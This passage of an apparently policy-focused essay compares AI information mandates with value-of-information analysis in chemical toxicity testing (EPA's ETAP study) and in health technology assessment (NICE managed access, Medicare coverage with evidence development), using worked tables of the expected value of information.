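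The more ordinary assumptions cause more trouble for information mandates. Reports cost money, they may arrive after some of the harm has happened, and developers may behave differently because they have to report. A government is also made up of people who disagree, and it may overreact to an alarming report, as officials arguably did when they forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Good's theorem therefore cannot show that a mandate is harmless, but it does help to locate the harm. If better information leaves a country worse off, at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed.

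### Higher stakes can make a report worthless

A greater danger does not always make a warning system worth more. The table shows this by changing only the size of the loss, while keeping the 10% prior, the $10 billion rule and the regime with 70% detection and 10% false alarms.

| Loss if the hazard is real | Best choice without reports | Decision threshold | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | No rule | 50% | $1 billion | $0 |
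| $60 billion | No rule | 16.7% | $5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| $100 billion | Either | 10% | $9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $200 billion | Strict rule | 5% | $9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | Strict rule | 1% | $9 billion | $0 |

A $20 billion loss is too small for even an alarm to justify the rule. If the loss is $200 billion, the expected loss without a rule is $20 billion, so the regulator should adopt the rule even without reports. The reports are then useful because they let the regulator drop the rule, at an acceptable risk, in the 84% of cases without an alarm. This saves $8.4 billion on average, but the regulator will sometimes miss a real hazard, at an average cost of $6 billion. The reports are therefore worth $2.4 billion, which comes from sparing developers and their customers a needless regulation.

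If the harm would be $1 trillion, the regulator should no longer skip the rule when there is no alarm. The hazard would still have a 3.6% chance of being real, an expected loss of about $36 billion, which is far more than the rule costs. The regulator should adopt the rule whatever the reports contain, so they are worth nothing to this decision. Perfect information would still be worth $9 billion because it could establish with certainty that the rule was unnecessary. An imperfect reporting regime could justify skipping the rule only if it detected more than about 92% of real hazards.

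The reports have some value when the loss is between about $23 billion and $280 billion. They are worth most at $100 billion, where the regulator has no reason to prefer either option and any evidence can decide the choice. Someone who believes advanced AI has as much as a 10% chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe therefore has a strong argument for the strict rule and a weak one for waiting to see what developers report.

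The one way to rescue the case for reports at these stakes is to drop the table's assumption that government makes the best choice on the evidence it already has. A real legislature might leave the trillion-dollar danger unregulated until something frightened it. Its expected loss would then be $100 billion, and acting on alarms would cut the total cost to $31.6 billion, so the same regime would be worth $68.4 billion. But passing the rule immediately would cost only $10 billion. This argument is uncomfortable for the mandate's defenders because it makes the mandate a second-best way to move a legislature that won't act on what it already knows.

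### When government may not act on the reports

The $2.6 billion in the base case also depends on government adopting the rule every time there is an alarm. In practice, the legislature may be deadlocked, the agency may lack the power to act, or developers may persuade officials that the alarm was false. If the chance that government acts when it should (the response probability) is 30%, the regime is worth 30% of $2.6 billion, or $0.78 billion. A regime costing $1 billion would then cost more than it is worth, although it would have been well worth adopting without this adjustment.

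Multiplying by a single figure assumes that government is equally likely to act on true and false alarms. If it acted on 30% of the true alarms but 60% of the false ones, perhaps because false alarms tend to involve smaller companies that cannot fight back, the value would fall further, to $0.51 billion. If officials investigated first and acted on only 10% of false alarms, the value would rise to $0.96 billion. The ability to check an alarm is therefore worth paying for separately.

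A 30% probability that the government will respond is no easier to establish than a 10% chance of a hazard, but leaving out the probability of a response is the same as assuming it is 100%. These figures exclude direct risk reduction, which does not depend on the government's response.

### When nobody can defend one prior

The 10% is the least well-supported number in the example. Nobody has a long record of similar AI hazards to estimate it from, and reasonable experts could disagree about it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) deals with decisions in which the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Iskandar warns against confusing the two different calculations that are possible in such cases.

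One calculation repeats the ordinary analysis for every probability in the range and reports the lowest and highest values, which Iskandar calls the envelope. Suppose experts put the chance of the hazard somewhere between 5% and 25%. In the base case, with a $60 billion loss, the reports are worth:

| Prior | Best choice without reports | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No rule | $0.8 billion |
| 10% | No rule | $2.6 billion |
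| 16.7% | Either | $5 billion |
| 25% | Strict rule | $3 billion |

The highest value is in the middle of the range of expert estimates, where the two options are equally good. An analyst who checked only the most optimistic and most pessimistic experts would report values of $0.8 billion to $3 billion and miss the highest value. Iskandar proves that the lowest EVPI is always at an extreme of the range of estimates, while the highest may be inside it. For imperfect information, even the lowest value may be inside the range, so the analyst has to search all of it.

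He shows how much this can matter using the choice between standard care and a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Under one reasonable set of assumptions, perfect information was worth £329 per patient. Across all the assumptions that the evidence allowed, its value ranged from £84 to £514, and the better treatment changed too. Research costing £50 per patient would have been worthwhile under every set of assumptions, and research costing £800 under none. At £250, the answer depended on the assumptions, although an analyst who had only the £329 figure would have concluded that the research was clearly worthwhile.

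The same test works for the reporting regime. With a 30% response probability at every prior, the regime is worth between $0.24 billion and $1.5 billion. If it costs $200 million, it is worth having whichever expert is right, and if it costs $2 billion, it is not worth having on any view. At $500 million, it is worth having with a 10% prior but not with a 5% prior, so its defenders would have to argue about the prior. If the experts disagreed more widely, with priors from 1% to 40%, the lowest value would be zero, and no regime with any cost would be worthwhile on every view.

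The other calculation starts from a method for choosing under disagreement. Iskandar works through a cautious method, which picks the option with the best guaranteed result across the whole range of priors. With priors from 5% to 25%, doing nothing could have an expected cost as high as $15 billion, while the strict rule never costs more than $10 billion, so a cautious regulator would adopt the strict rule. If the regulator had the reports and acted on them, its expected cost would be at most $7 billion, so the reports are worth $3 billion to it.

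In this example the cautious answer lies inside the envelope, but Iskandar shows that it need not. Suppose there are two options and two states, and each option gains 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other. Perfect information is worth between 0 and 1 under any single prior. It is worth 2 to a cautious decision-maker who has no idea which state is more likely, because she could lose 1 without it and is sure to gain 1 with it. The value falls back within that range if she can choose by tossing a coin, though a legislature would struggle to defend that.

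Caution can therefore make information look more valuable than it would be to anyone with a definite opinion about the risk. A defender of a mandate could exploit this by trying several decision rules and publishing the most favourable result, and an opponent could publish the least favourable. Iskandar proposes that the analyst choose the rule before seeing any results.

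## How environmental regulators have valued toxicity tests

Chemical regulators also have to decide whether more evidence is worth its cost, and they have better data for the calculation than AI regulators do. About 42,000 chemicals are in active commercial use in the United States. Only 15% of them have results from standard repeated-dose animal tests, and only 1.8% have a published federal health assessment, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) draft study, *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023). US law requires a full set of tests for a pesticide used on food but no particular test for most industrial chemicals.

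### Early studies of animal testing

In 1988 Lester Lave and colleagues asked whether it was worth dosing rats and mice for their whole lives to find out if a chemical causes cancer. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes their method as a two-by-two table of whether the chemical causes cancer in humans and whether the rodent test is positive. The earlier example of a reporting regime with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate has the same structure. Lave's team found that, for most chemicals, the test was not cost-effective compared with no testing. Even a fairly accurate test may not be cost-effective, because a correct result saves little when few people are exposed to the chemical or when it is very unlikely to be dangerous.

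Later studies used more realistic models. In 1997 Thompson and Evans studied perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, and considered workers, their families, customers and the general public separately. Hagiwara's team reports that Thompson and Evans found better information about the solvent's toxicity was possibly worth more than better information about exposure.

In *Tiered Chemical Testing* (2004), Yokota, Gray and colleagues examined a voluntary EPA programme on chemicals that children may encounter. Manufacturers were to supply basic data first and more detailed tests only if these seemed necessary, so someone had to decide when the existing data were good enough. That decision depended heavily on people's exposure to the chemical and the cost of controlling it, neither of which a toxicity test can measure. They also counted the cost of delaying controls, and modelled an official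 who cannot regulate a chemical without animal results for it. A test can be valuable to that official even when the danger is already fairly clear.

### What a late answer is worth

The expected value of sample information (EVSI), as calculated so far, treats a report as if it arrived immediately. Hagiwara and colleagues define the expected value of delayed sample information (EVDSI), which includes the harm that people suffer while the regulator waits:

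EVDSI = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of waiting for the result and then choosing

Cost of delay = EVSI − EVDSI

Net benefit = EVDSI − cost of the test

They illustrate this with two hypothetical tests of a chemical that exposes 350 million people to a small risk of death. Test A takes one year and costs $5,000. Test B takes five years and costs $5 million, but leaves much less uncertainty about how toxic the chemical is. If the results were available immediately, Test A would be worth $9.8 billion and Test B $11.3 billion. Waiting for the results costs $2.9 billion for Test A and $13.5 billion for Test B. Test A is therefore worth about $7 billion, while Test B is worth minus $2.3 billion. Even perfect information about toxicity would be worth minus $2 billion if it took five years to arrive.

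These negative values are consistent with Good's theorem about free information, which assumes that getting the information takes no time. In this example, the regulator's best choice without a test is to cut exposure by 73% immediately, but the model assumes it cannot do so while a test is under way. A temporary restriction during testing would remove much of the loss from delay.

A slower test can still be better. When the regulator starts with a narrower range of toxicity estimates, the best immediate cut falls to 24%, so waiting does less harm. Test B, the slower test, is then worth $701 million, compared with $646 million for Test A. Test B also does better when a regulator needs strong proof before acting, because Test A seldom provides it. Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that precision is most likely to justify a delay when the risk is neither very low nor very high.

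Price, Hubbell and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, offer a simpler measure that does not require a dollar value for health. They divide the cost of a test by the number of years in which it supports a correct decision, counting later years for less. In their example, a test costs $5 million, takes ten years and leads to the correct decision 90% of the time. Over 20 years, at a 3% discount rate, it costs $850,000 per year of correct decisions. They found that making a test five times cheaper or faster can matter more than making it five times more precise, but that precision becomes about as important as cost and speed when decisions depend on small differences in risk.

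### EPA's five-day alternative to a two-year test

EPA applied the Hagiwara method to a real choice between two ways of assessing chemicals that have no toxicity data. The traditional way is to dose groups of at least 100 rodents for up to two years, look for illness and organ damage, and write a full health assessment. In the alternative, the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP), scientists dose rats for five days, measure gene activity in 12 kinds of tissue, and find the highest dose that causes no coordinated changes. They convert this to an equivalent human dose and divide it by a safety factor to get a daily dose that is unlikely to cause harm over a lifetime.

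*The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)* (Harrill, 2024) uses the industrial chemical MOPA as an example. The most sensitive tissue was the rat uterus, which gave an equivalent human dose of 0.0279 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing that dose by 300 gave a safe daily dose of about 0.00009 milligrams per kilogram.

| | ETAP | Traditional assessment |
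|---|---|---|
| **Time to a result** | 6 months | 8 years: 4 for the test and 4 for the assessment |
| **Cost of testing** | $200,000 | $4 million |
| **Typical error in the toxic dose after testing** | A factor of about 2.5 | A factor of about 2.1 |

Before any test, an estimate of a chemical's toxicity is typically off by a factor of about eight. EPA based its pre-test estimate on 608 chemicals that had already been studied, whose toxicity varied about a millionfold. For exposure, it used computer estimates for 1,578 chemicals in consumer products and food packaging, which it sorted into nine groups by average exposure and how much exposure varied between people. The main analysis assumed that all 330 million Americans encounter the chemical, that each case of illness costs $10,000 a year, and that eliminating exposure would cost $23.1 billion a year. It covered 20 years, allowed two years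 to put a regulation into effect, and discounted future costs and benefits by 5% a year.

EPA modelled two kinds of regulator. The benefit-risk regulator chooses the cut in exposure that minimises the total of health costs and control costs. It can always make a decision, even with poor evidence. The target-risk regulator ignores the cost of controls. It cuts exposure by 90% if it is 95% sure that the average risk exceeds one in a million, and does nothing if it is 95% sure that the risk is lower. Otherwise it cannot decide and asks for more evidence.

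For the benefit-risk regulator, the draft's results in four of the nine exposure groups were as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Average exposure (variation between people) | Best immediate cut without a test | ETAP: value if instant | ETAP: net benefit | Traditional: value if instant | Traditional: net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (medium) | None | 18.3 | 17.5 | 20.8 | 8.9 |
| Medium (medium) | 78% | 132.9 | 120.8 | 142.7 | −25.9 |
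| High (medium) | 100% | 87.7 | 17.3 | 103.0 | −848.9 |
| High (high) | 100% | 47.1 | −52.5 | 58.7 | −1,283.5 |

The traditional assessment would be worth more than ETAP in every row if it were instant, but ETAP always has the higher net benefit once delay is included. Both tests would be most valuable at medium exposure, where the right decision is least obvious. In the last row, even six months is too long to wait, and the regulator should eliminate exposure without testing.

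A net benefit of minus $25.9 billion means that waiting eight years for the traditional assessment is worse than immediately cutting exposure to an untested chemical by 78%. Under EPA's assumptions, that cut would cost about $13 billion a year. Few agencies could impose such a rule or defend it in court. If the alternative to testing is doing nothing, the traditional assessment could be well worth having.

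The target-risk regulator is closer to this situation because it cannot act without a test. At medium exposure, ETAP has a net benefit of $284 billion and the traditional assessment $135 billion. Regulation takes two years, so an instant result would leave 18 of the 20 years with lower exposure. ETAP leaves 17.5, while the traditional assessment leaves ten, all of them late and therefore heavily discounted. ETAP keeps 96% of the value it would have if it were instant, compared with 43% for the traditional assessment. To match ETAP's net benefit, the traditional assessment would have to be more than twice as valuable as ETAP if both were instant, but it would be only 6% more valuable.

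EPA's figures also show that a toxicity test often can't settle whether to regulate a chemical. At medium exposure, the target-risk regulator remains undecided about 73% of the time after ETAP and about 64% after the traditional assessment. Even with perfect knowledge of toxicity, it would be undecided 52% of the time, because it still wouldn't know how much of the chemical people absorb. ETAP, the less precise test, also leads to more regulation. The benefit-risk regulator would restrict 33% of chemicals in this group with perfect knowledge of toxicity, 41% after a traditional assessment and 45% after ETAP. The net benefits already include the cost of these extra restrictions, but that may not satisfy the companies that pay it.

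The model counts only benefits from later regulation, not direct risk reduction such as a manufacturer dropping a chemical after a bad result. It also assumes that the regulator always acts on what it learns. For chemicals, that assumption hardly affects whether a test is worthwhile. In the first row of the table, where the regulator would otherwise do nothing and ETAP costs $200,000, the test would pay for itself even if officials had only a one-in-50,000 chance of acting on it.

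### How well the result holds up

EPA varied its assumptions to see whether ETAP would still come out ahead. At medium exposure, the benefit-risk regulator's results changed as follows:

- If each case of illness costs $110,000 a year, roughly EPA's annual value for a death, both tests have negative net benefits. The danger is serious enough to justify eliminating exposure immediately.
- If eliminating exposure costs at most $578 million a year, both are negative again, because control is cheap enough to impose without a test.
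- If only 33 million people encounter the chemical, ETAP is worth $11.8 billion and the traditional assessment $6.3 billion.
- If ETAP is less accurate than EPA assumed, its net benefit falls from $121 billion to $101 billion, still far above the traditional assessment's.

The last change matters more to the target-risk regulator. When average exposure is low, a less accurate ETAP seldom gives that regulator enough certainty to act, and the traditional assessment has the higher net benefit.

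A panel of outside experts reviewed the draft in July 2023. In the EPA Board of Scientific Counselors' *Responses to Charge Questions* (2023), the panel called the study an "ambitious and appropriate" use of the method and considered its conclusion almost obvious, provided ETAP gives reliable results. But it identified several weaknesses.

EPA chose a prior that assumed it knew nothing about the chemical, but most chemicals have some relevant data. Scientists can often estimate toxicity from a chemical's structure or from a simple test of the lethal dose. A regulator that starts with this information has less to learn from either of the tests EPA was valuing.

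The panel also wanted EPA to justify the eight-year figure for the traditional test. Half of that time is spent writing and reviewing the assessment, whereas ETAP uses a standard template that needs little interpretation. Part of ETAP's advantage therefore comes from faster paperwork, which EPA could also introduce for the traditional test. The panel suggested comparing the two tests with equally streamlined assessments and adding other options, such as a 90-day animal study. It also thought that better exposure data might often be a better use of money than more toxicity testing.

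EPA had based its control costs on air pollution programmes, although both tests concern chemicals that people swallow. The panel asked for more relevant figures, such as the cost of removing chemicals from drinking water. In the draft's data on European chemical restrictions, the average cost was only about $51 million a year and the median $5.7 million. Finally, ETAP estimates a safe dose without identifying the illness that a higher dose would cause. The panel said this loses some value, which EPA had not counted. Doctors, for instance, would want to know whether to look for liver damage or infertility.

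The final version, *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion. According to Harrill, it covered 360 scenarios, including traditional assessments that took six or 14 years, ETAPs that took up to two years, and discount rates of 3% and 7%. The benefit-risk regulator preferred ETAP in 82% of its scenarios and no test in the other 18%. The target-risk regulator needed no test in 7% of its scenarios, and ETAP had the higher net benefit in 89% of the rest. These percentages show that ETAP was the better choice under many assumptions, but they don't measure how likely it is to be the right choice for the next chemical, because they depend on which scenarios the analysts chose to run. In the draft, more than half the scenarios came from dividing the same exposure data into smaller groups.

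### Why these analyses rarely decide a rule

EPA adopted ETAP in March 2024, so this analysis accompanied a real decision, but that decision was about which method to offer and did not restrict any chemical. Harrill said that EPA aimed to complete three to five ETAPs a year. At five a year, it would need about 7,000 years to cover the active chemicals that lack standard animal tests. If each test brings billions of dollars in net benefits, EPA should be running far more of them. The low target suggests that budgets and staff limit testing more than any calculation of its value does.

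Most earlier studies were even less connected to a decision. Yokota and Thompson reviewed the method's use in health risk management in *Value of Information Literature Analysis* (2004) and found that researchers mostly wanted to demonstrate its usefulness and seldom applied it to decisions that managers actually faced. They thought this was partly because the models were hard to build and solve. Faster computers have made the arithmetic easier, but Hagiwara and colleagues still list many judgements that can change the answer, including the value of a life, the time horizon, the discount rate and links between uncertain inputs.

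Real regulators also follow rules that are less clear than those in the models. Hagiwara's team says that neither of the decision-makers it modelled perfectly matches an actual agency. A legal limit on control costs or a concern for fairness could change the result. In 2009 the US National Academies recommended formal analysis for decisions that were already "highly quantified and well-structured", especially those with very high stakes, clear decision rules and serious risks from delay. Many regulatory decisions lack at least one of these features.

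An agency may also decline to estimate the benefits of regulation. According to Issues in Science and Technology (2026), EPA recently proposed looser controls on plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen. The agency estimated the industry's savings but not the health benefits that people would lose. Without a figure for harm, it cannot weigh benefits against risks. If officials treat the missing figure as zero, evidence that a chemical is dangerous cannot change their decision, so it has no value to them.

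The method can also support less testing. *Value of information case study strongly supports use of the Threshold* (Simon, Ryman and Becker, 2024) applied EPA's framework to the Threshold of Toxicological Concern, a default exposure level below which an untested chemical is unlikely to do harm. Ryman and Becker work for the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, and Becker sat on the panel that reviewed EPA's study. Their affiliation doesn't make them wrong, and a default that is available immediately does avoid the cost of delay.

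### What carries over to AI

The treatment of time also applies to information mandates. An analyst should count all the time between the event and the new rule, including the time needed to collect the information, interpret it, make a decision and put it into effect. If a model stays in use for two years, and officials need six months to get a useful report and another six to act, they lose half of the period in which they could have prevented harm. California's yearly incident summaries could take even longer.

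A quick, rough test of every new model may therefore be worth more than a thorough audit completed after most people have stopped using the model. The ETAP study supports this only where people are already exposed while officials wait. If a developer has to hold back a model until testing is complete, a delay prevents exposure but also keeps people from benefiting from the model.

The distinction between toxicity and exposure is also useful for AI. A test may show that a model can help someone attack a computer network, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how well potential victims can defend themselves. EPA's target-risk regulator often remained undecided even with perfect knowledge of toxicity, and an AI regulator could remain undecided even with excellent capability tests. A mandate that covers access and actual misuse might then provide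 more useful information than another capability test.

The numbers from toxicity testing can't be applied directly to AI. EPA could use data on hundreds of chemicals to estimate how toxic an untested one might be. There have been far fewer frontier AI models, and a new one may differ from its predecessors in the ability that makes it dangerous. An analyst could still use earlier models as a reference class, but would need to test a much wider range of priors.

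EPA could also estimate ETAP's accuracy, because scientists had run both short gene-activity studies and two-year tests on the same 14 chemicals. A comparable check for AI would need a group of models with both quick test results and reliable measurements of the harm they later caused. Without such a check, estimates of a reporting regime's detection and false-alarm rates are largely guesses.

Chemicals also have a measurable dose, and regulators can describe a control as a percentage cut in exposure with an estimated cost. AI has no agreed unit of exposure, and its possible controls, from audits to blocking a release, do not fall on a single scale.

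## How health agencies decide whether more evidence is worth its cost

Health services regularly face new treatments that look promising but have little evidence behind them. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for them. NICE can say yes, say no, or ask for more evidence, so its position is similar to that of a legislature considering an information mandate. Health agencies have attached evidence requirements to treatments for two decades, so researchers can check how often the evidence arrived and whether it changed anything.

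### Two separate decisions

NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. NICE compares the cost of each extra QALY with a threshold, which stood at £20,000 to £30,000 from 1999. In December 2025 it announced an increase to £25,000 to £35,000, according to Yorkshire Cancer Research's *What changes to NICE cost effectiveness thresholds for new drugs could mean*. The threshold turns health into money, so that one figure can describe a treatment's value:

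Net benefit = (extra QALYs × threshold) − extra cost

Suppose a new drug is expected to give each patient an extra half a QALY and costs £10,000 more than the old one. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, its expected net benefit is £2,500 per patient. But the trial was small, and there is a 30% chance that the new drug is the worse choice. The evidence that the drug is good value is not statistically significant by the usual standard, so a cautious committee might turn it down.

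Karl Claxton's *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) explains why waiting for statistical significance would be a mistake. The committee cannot avoid choosing, because patients who don't get the new drug will get the old one, which costs them £2,500 each on average. An agency should therefore adopt whichever option has the higher expected net benefit, however uncertain it is. The uncertainty matters when the agency decides whether to pay for more research, which it should do only if the research is worth more than it costs. Because the two decisions are separate, the agency can be right to approve a drug and also fund another trial, or to do neither.

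A legislator who followed this reasoning would first use the evidence available today to decide whether to require audits of AI developers, and then ask whether a reporting mandate was worth its cost. Uncertainty would not be a reason for or against requiring audits.

The argument has limits. It assumes a decision-maker who cares only about the average result. That is reasonable for an agency that makes dozens of decisions a year, since its mistakes tend to even out, but less reasonable for a single decision that could end in catastrophe. The decisions to pay for a drug and to gather more evidence also affect each other. Once a health service pays for a drug, the manufacturer has less reason to fund another trial, and doctors and patients will resist losing the drug if later results are bad.

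NICE has followed Claxton's rule only in part. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* examined 29 NICE appraisals of cancer drugs from 2014 to 2016, and NICE recommended funding in 23 of them. Committees based these decisions on the expected cost per QALY rather than the uncertainty around it. Since 2016, however, they have been able to offer a cancer drug temporary rather than routine funding because its evidence is too uncertain.

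### From a model to the value of a trial

The accepted method comes from a task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) explains it for officials who have to use the results.

Analysts first build a model of the disease that predicts costs and QALYs under each treatment. They give every uncertain input a range of possible values, with a probability for each. If nobody has data on an input, the range should be wide, and experts can help set it. Leaving the input out would imply that its value is known exactly.

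A computer then picks a random value for every input, runs the model, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. Each run represents one way the world might be. Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the next step with five runs and three treatments, X, Y and Z. Treatment Y has the best average result, 13 QALYs after allowing for costs, so the agency should choose it. Another treatment would have been better in three of the five runs, so Y has a 60% chance of being the wrong choice. An agency that could pick the best treatment in every run would average 15 QALYs. The difference, 2 QALYs per patient, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the most that any research could be worth.

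The agency can use the same information for every later patient. If 100 people a year need treatment and the choice will matter for five years, the population EVPI is 943 QALYs, slightly below 1,000 because later benefits count for less. At $50,000 per QALY, that is worth about $47 million.

The five-year time horizon is often the weakest part of the calculation. A new rival drug or an expired patent can make the choice irrelevant much sooner. Fenwick and colleagues found that published studies usually assume one year and then 10 to 20 years, without clear justification, although the result can depend heavily on the time horizon. They recommend that analysts justify the horizon they choose and test others.

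Analysts next identify which inputs are worth studying by calculating the value of knowing each group of related inputs perfectly. They then estimate the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for a particular trial, with a given number of patients and length of follow-up. The trial's net benefit is its EVSI minus its fixed costs, its cost per participant, and the health that participants lose if they receive the worse treatment. Analysts repeat the calculation for several designs and choose the one with the highest net benefit. If every design has a negative net benefit, the existing evidence is good enough.

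*The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* applied the method to U@Uni, a programme that encourages new university students to adopt healthier habits. The EVPI was £39 per student for a decision about developing and running the programme. With 464,891 people starting university in Britain in a year, the population EVPI was £18.3 million for the first year. The most important uncertainties were how much the programme increased exercise and how many non-smokers would take up smoking without it. For a decision only about rolling the programme out, the EVPI was £1.71 per student, or about £0.8 million for one year's intake. A £2 million study could therefore have been worthwhile for the first decision, but not for the second unless later intakes also benefited.

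The value of a particular trial scales up in the same way, except that only people who come after the trial ends can benefit. Suppose that U@Uni would be relevant to five yearly intakes, and that a two-year trial costs £3 million and is worth £10 for each later student. The last three intakes benefit, so the trial is worth £13.9 million, or £10.9 million after its cost. The trial figures are invented and ignore discounting. As with toxicity tests, a slower, more precise trial could be worth less than a faster, less precise one.

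As in chemical regulation, officials seldom use the full method for real decisions. Fenwick and colleagues attribute this partly to its reputation for complexity and partly to a shortage of people trained to use it.

### Paying for a treatment while the evidence comes in

An agency that wants more evidence has to decide who gets the treatment in the meantime. Its options have rough equivalents for AI models.

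| Decision | Who gets the treatment | When it makes sense | Closest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | All eligible patients | Good value, and research would cost more than it is worth | Release with no reporting duty |
| **Approve with research** | All eligible patients, while a study runs | Good value, research is worthwhile, and approval is easy to reverse | Release while the developer files reports |
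| **Only in research** | Only patients in the study | Research is worthwhile, but general use would prevent it or commit money that nobody can recover | Access only for testers and selected users who supply data |
| **Reject** | Nobody | Poor value, and research is not worthwhile | No release |

A hospital that buys an expensive scanner can't get its money back if the scanner turns out to be useless. That is a reason to pay for it only within a study, even when it looks like good value. But patients outside the study then miss scans that would probably have helped them.

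England's version of conditional funding is called managed access. According to NICE's *Managed access*, it consists of a data collection agreement and a commercial agreement, and lasts at most five years. The company usually gives a discount during this period, after which NICE appraises the drug again. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, calls its version coverage with evidence development.

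California's SB 53 comes closest to approval with research, since developers can release a model and report on it afterwards. But the law sets no date for an official decision about the model, whereas managed access is temporary by design, and a company loses its funding unless it comes back with evidence.

The threat to end funding must be credible, and someone has to bear the consequences. *Elosulfase alfa in the treatment of mucopolysaccharidosis type IVA* explains that the NHS agreed to fund elosulfase alfa, a drug for a rare inherited disease, on the condition that all patients would lose NHS funding for it if NICE rejected it after five years. Thomas Strong, who led NICE's managed access team, said in 20Sense's *Inspiration for Canada* (2023) that such terms caused patients a lot of anxiety. Under a newer fund for other medicines, the company must keep paying for existing patients if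 NICE rejects a medicine.

### How often the evidence arrived

England's Cancer Drugs Fund has the best-documented record. Kang and Cairns (2022), in *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right*, followed the first 24 drugs to leave the fund after its 2016 reform. NICE was supposed to reappraise each drug within about two years, but the average gap between appraisals was almost three. It recommended 21 of the drugs for routine funding, 18 on the same terms and three with minor changes. It did not recommend the other three, one because the company stopped pursuing its case.

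The value of the new evidence depends on what the committee would have decided without it, which the 12.5% rejection rate does not show. The data had no value for the decisions on the other 21 drugs if the committee would have approved them anyway, but considerable value if it would have refused them, unless a lower price changed its mind. Evidence can also improve a decision without reversing an approval, since companies can offer a new price at the second appraisal. Strong described this as a benefit of the system because the two sides can renegotiate when a drug proves less effective than its maker hoped.

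Uncertainties about drugs in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund often remained at the second appraisal. In *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, Okediji, Austin and colleagues presented preliminary results in November 2026 for 12 drugs chosen at random. NICE had named 30 uncertainties when the drugs entered the fund. By the second appraisal, 37% of these were resolved, 17% partly resolved and 47% unresolved. The study does not yet show how much the unresolved ones mattered, and some may have been too minor to affect the decision.

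Most of the useful evidence came from clinical trials that were already running. Kang and Cairns found that longer follow-up of trial patients settled many questions about survival, while data from ordinary NHS care did little to settle them. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason: companies and committees rarely put the NHS data into the model, even when they could have. Analysts working for NICE later added the unused data. Patients in ordinary care typically died sooner than those in the trials, and often stopped treatment earlier. The cost per QALY rose by at least 20% in five cases, and in one it tripled. In five of the 11 appraisals reviewed, the new figure would probably have influenced the committee. That share is likely higher than normal, because the analysts mostly chose drugs whose NHS results seemed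 to differ from the trial results.

The NHS data also covered only patients who took the new drug, with no comparison group on the alternative. AI incident reports have a similar gap, since they describe harm involving frontier models but don't show how much of it would have happened without those models.

Medicare's record is worse. Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, found 27 conditional programmes since 2005. Medicare had lifted the data requirement in four, after between four and 12 years, and had withdrawn national coverage in two, after ten and 13. Four programmes had no approved study. One covered home oxygen for cluster headaches, which Medicare agreed in 2011 to fund for patients in a study. Nobody had much to gain from running a study, and Medicare gave up after ten years. Zeitler and colleagues blame the lack of a timetable for reconsidering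 coverage and the lack of initial agreement on who would pay for the research and what result would count as success.

Even when Medicare did reconsider a decision, it relied mostly on studies it had not required. *Evaluation of Evidence Informing Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Decision Updates* (Mooghali, Moneer and colleagues, 2024) found that Medicare had updated only ten of 26 decisions, after a median of 7.9 years, and that 24% of the publications officials cited came from the required studies. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the 116 approved studies had reported any results by July 2023. But those studies had produced 556 publications, and clinical guidelines cited more than a quarter of the papers from trials, so the research was useful to doctors even when Medicare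 didn't act on it. Published AI reports could similarly help insurers, customers and researchers, and a calculation that covers only the government's decision would miss these benefits.

The Dutch scheme is stricter. It pays only for patients who take part in data collection, and the company, doctors, patients' representatives and officials must first sign an agreement that includes a plan for ending treatment. Versteeg, Stam and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit*, report that between 2019 and April 2025 only six medicines had entered the scheme or were about to enter it. Two moved to normal funding after 22 months, mainly because of international data. Two others left for reasons unrelated to the scheme. One lost its European authorisation, and the manufacturer stopped making the other. Versteeg and colleagues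 say it is too early to judge whether the data are useful.

Health agencies are already looking for alternatives. Entries to the Cancer Drugs Fund peaked between 2017 and 2019 and have since declined. *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025) links the decline to more flexible pricing. A large enough discount can make a drug good value even on pessimistic assumptions, in which case more evidence is worth little. In the United States, Medicare is introducing a scheme to work with device makers earlier, so that the evidence the makers gather for safety regulators also covers what Medicare needs to know, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, FDA announce new program to speed up Medicare coverage*.

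### Why AI is harder

NICE specifies the evidence it wants, receives it and makes the recommendation. California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but the legislature and the governor have the power to require audits, and the federal government may have the power to restrict a release.

NICE also has an explicit threshold, so analysts can calculate how much the evidence would have to change to alter a decision. No government has said how much it would pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by a given amount, but one could choose to. NICE's threshold is itself a political judgement, and the British government has consulted on letting ministers set it.

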